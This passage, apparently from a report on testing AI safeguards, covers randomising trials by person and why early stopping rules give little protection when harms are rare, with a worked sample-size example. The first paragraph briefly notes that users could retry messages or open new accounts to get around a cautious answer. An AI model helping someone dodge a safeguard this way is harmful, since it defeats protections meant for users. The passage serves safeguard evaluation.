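In a trial, the company should randomise by person rather than by message or account, as far as it can identify people. Otherwise, someone who gets a cautious answer could try again with a new message or account until they get an ordinary one.

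Trials can also stop early if one group does clearly worse, but this offers limited protection when harms are rare. In the earlier example of a safeguard that halves a risk of 1 in 10,000, each group needed about 470,000 accounts. Halfway through, the company would expect about 24 harms in the group without the safeguard and 12 in the group with it. A common stopping rule with one interim check requires a difference of about 2.8 standard errors at that point, but the expected difference is only about 2. The trial would have about a one in five chance of stopping halfway.
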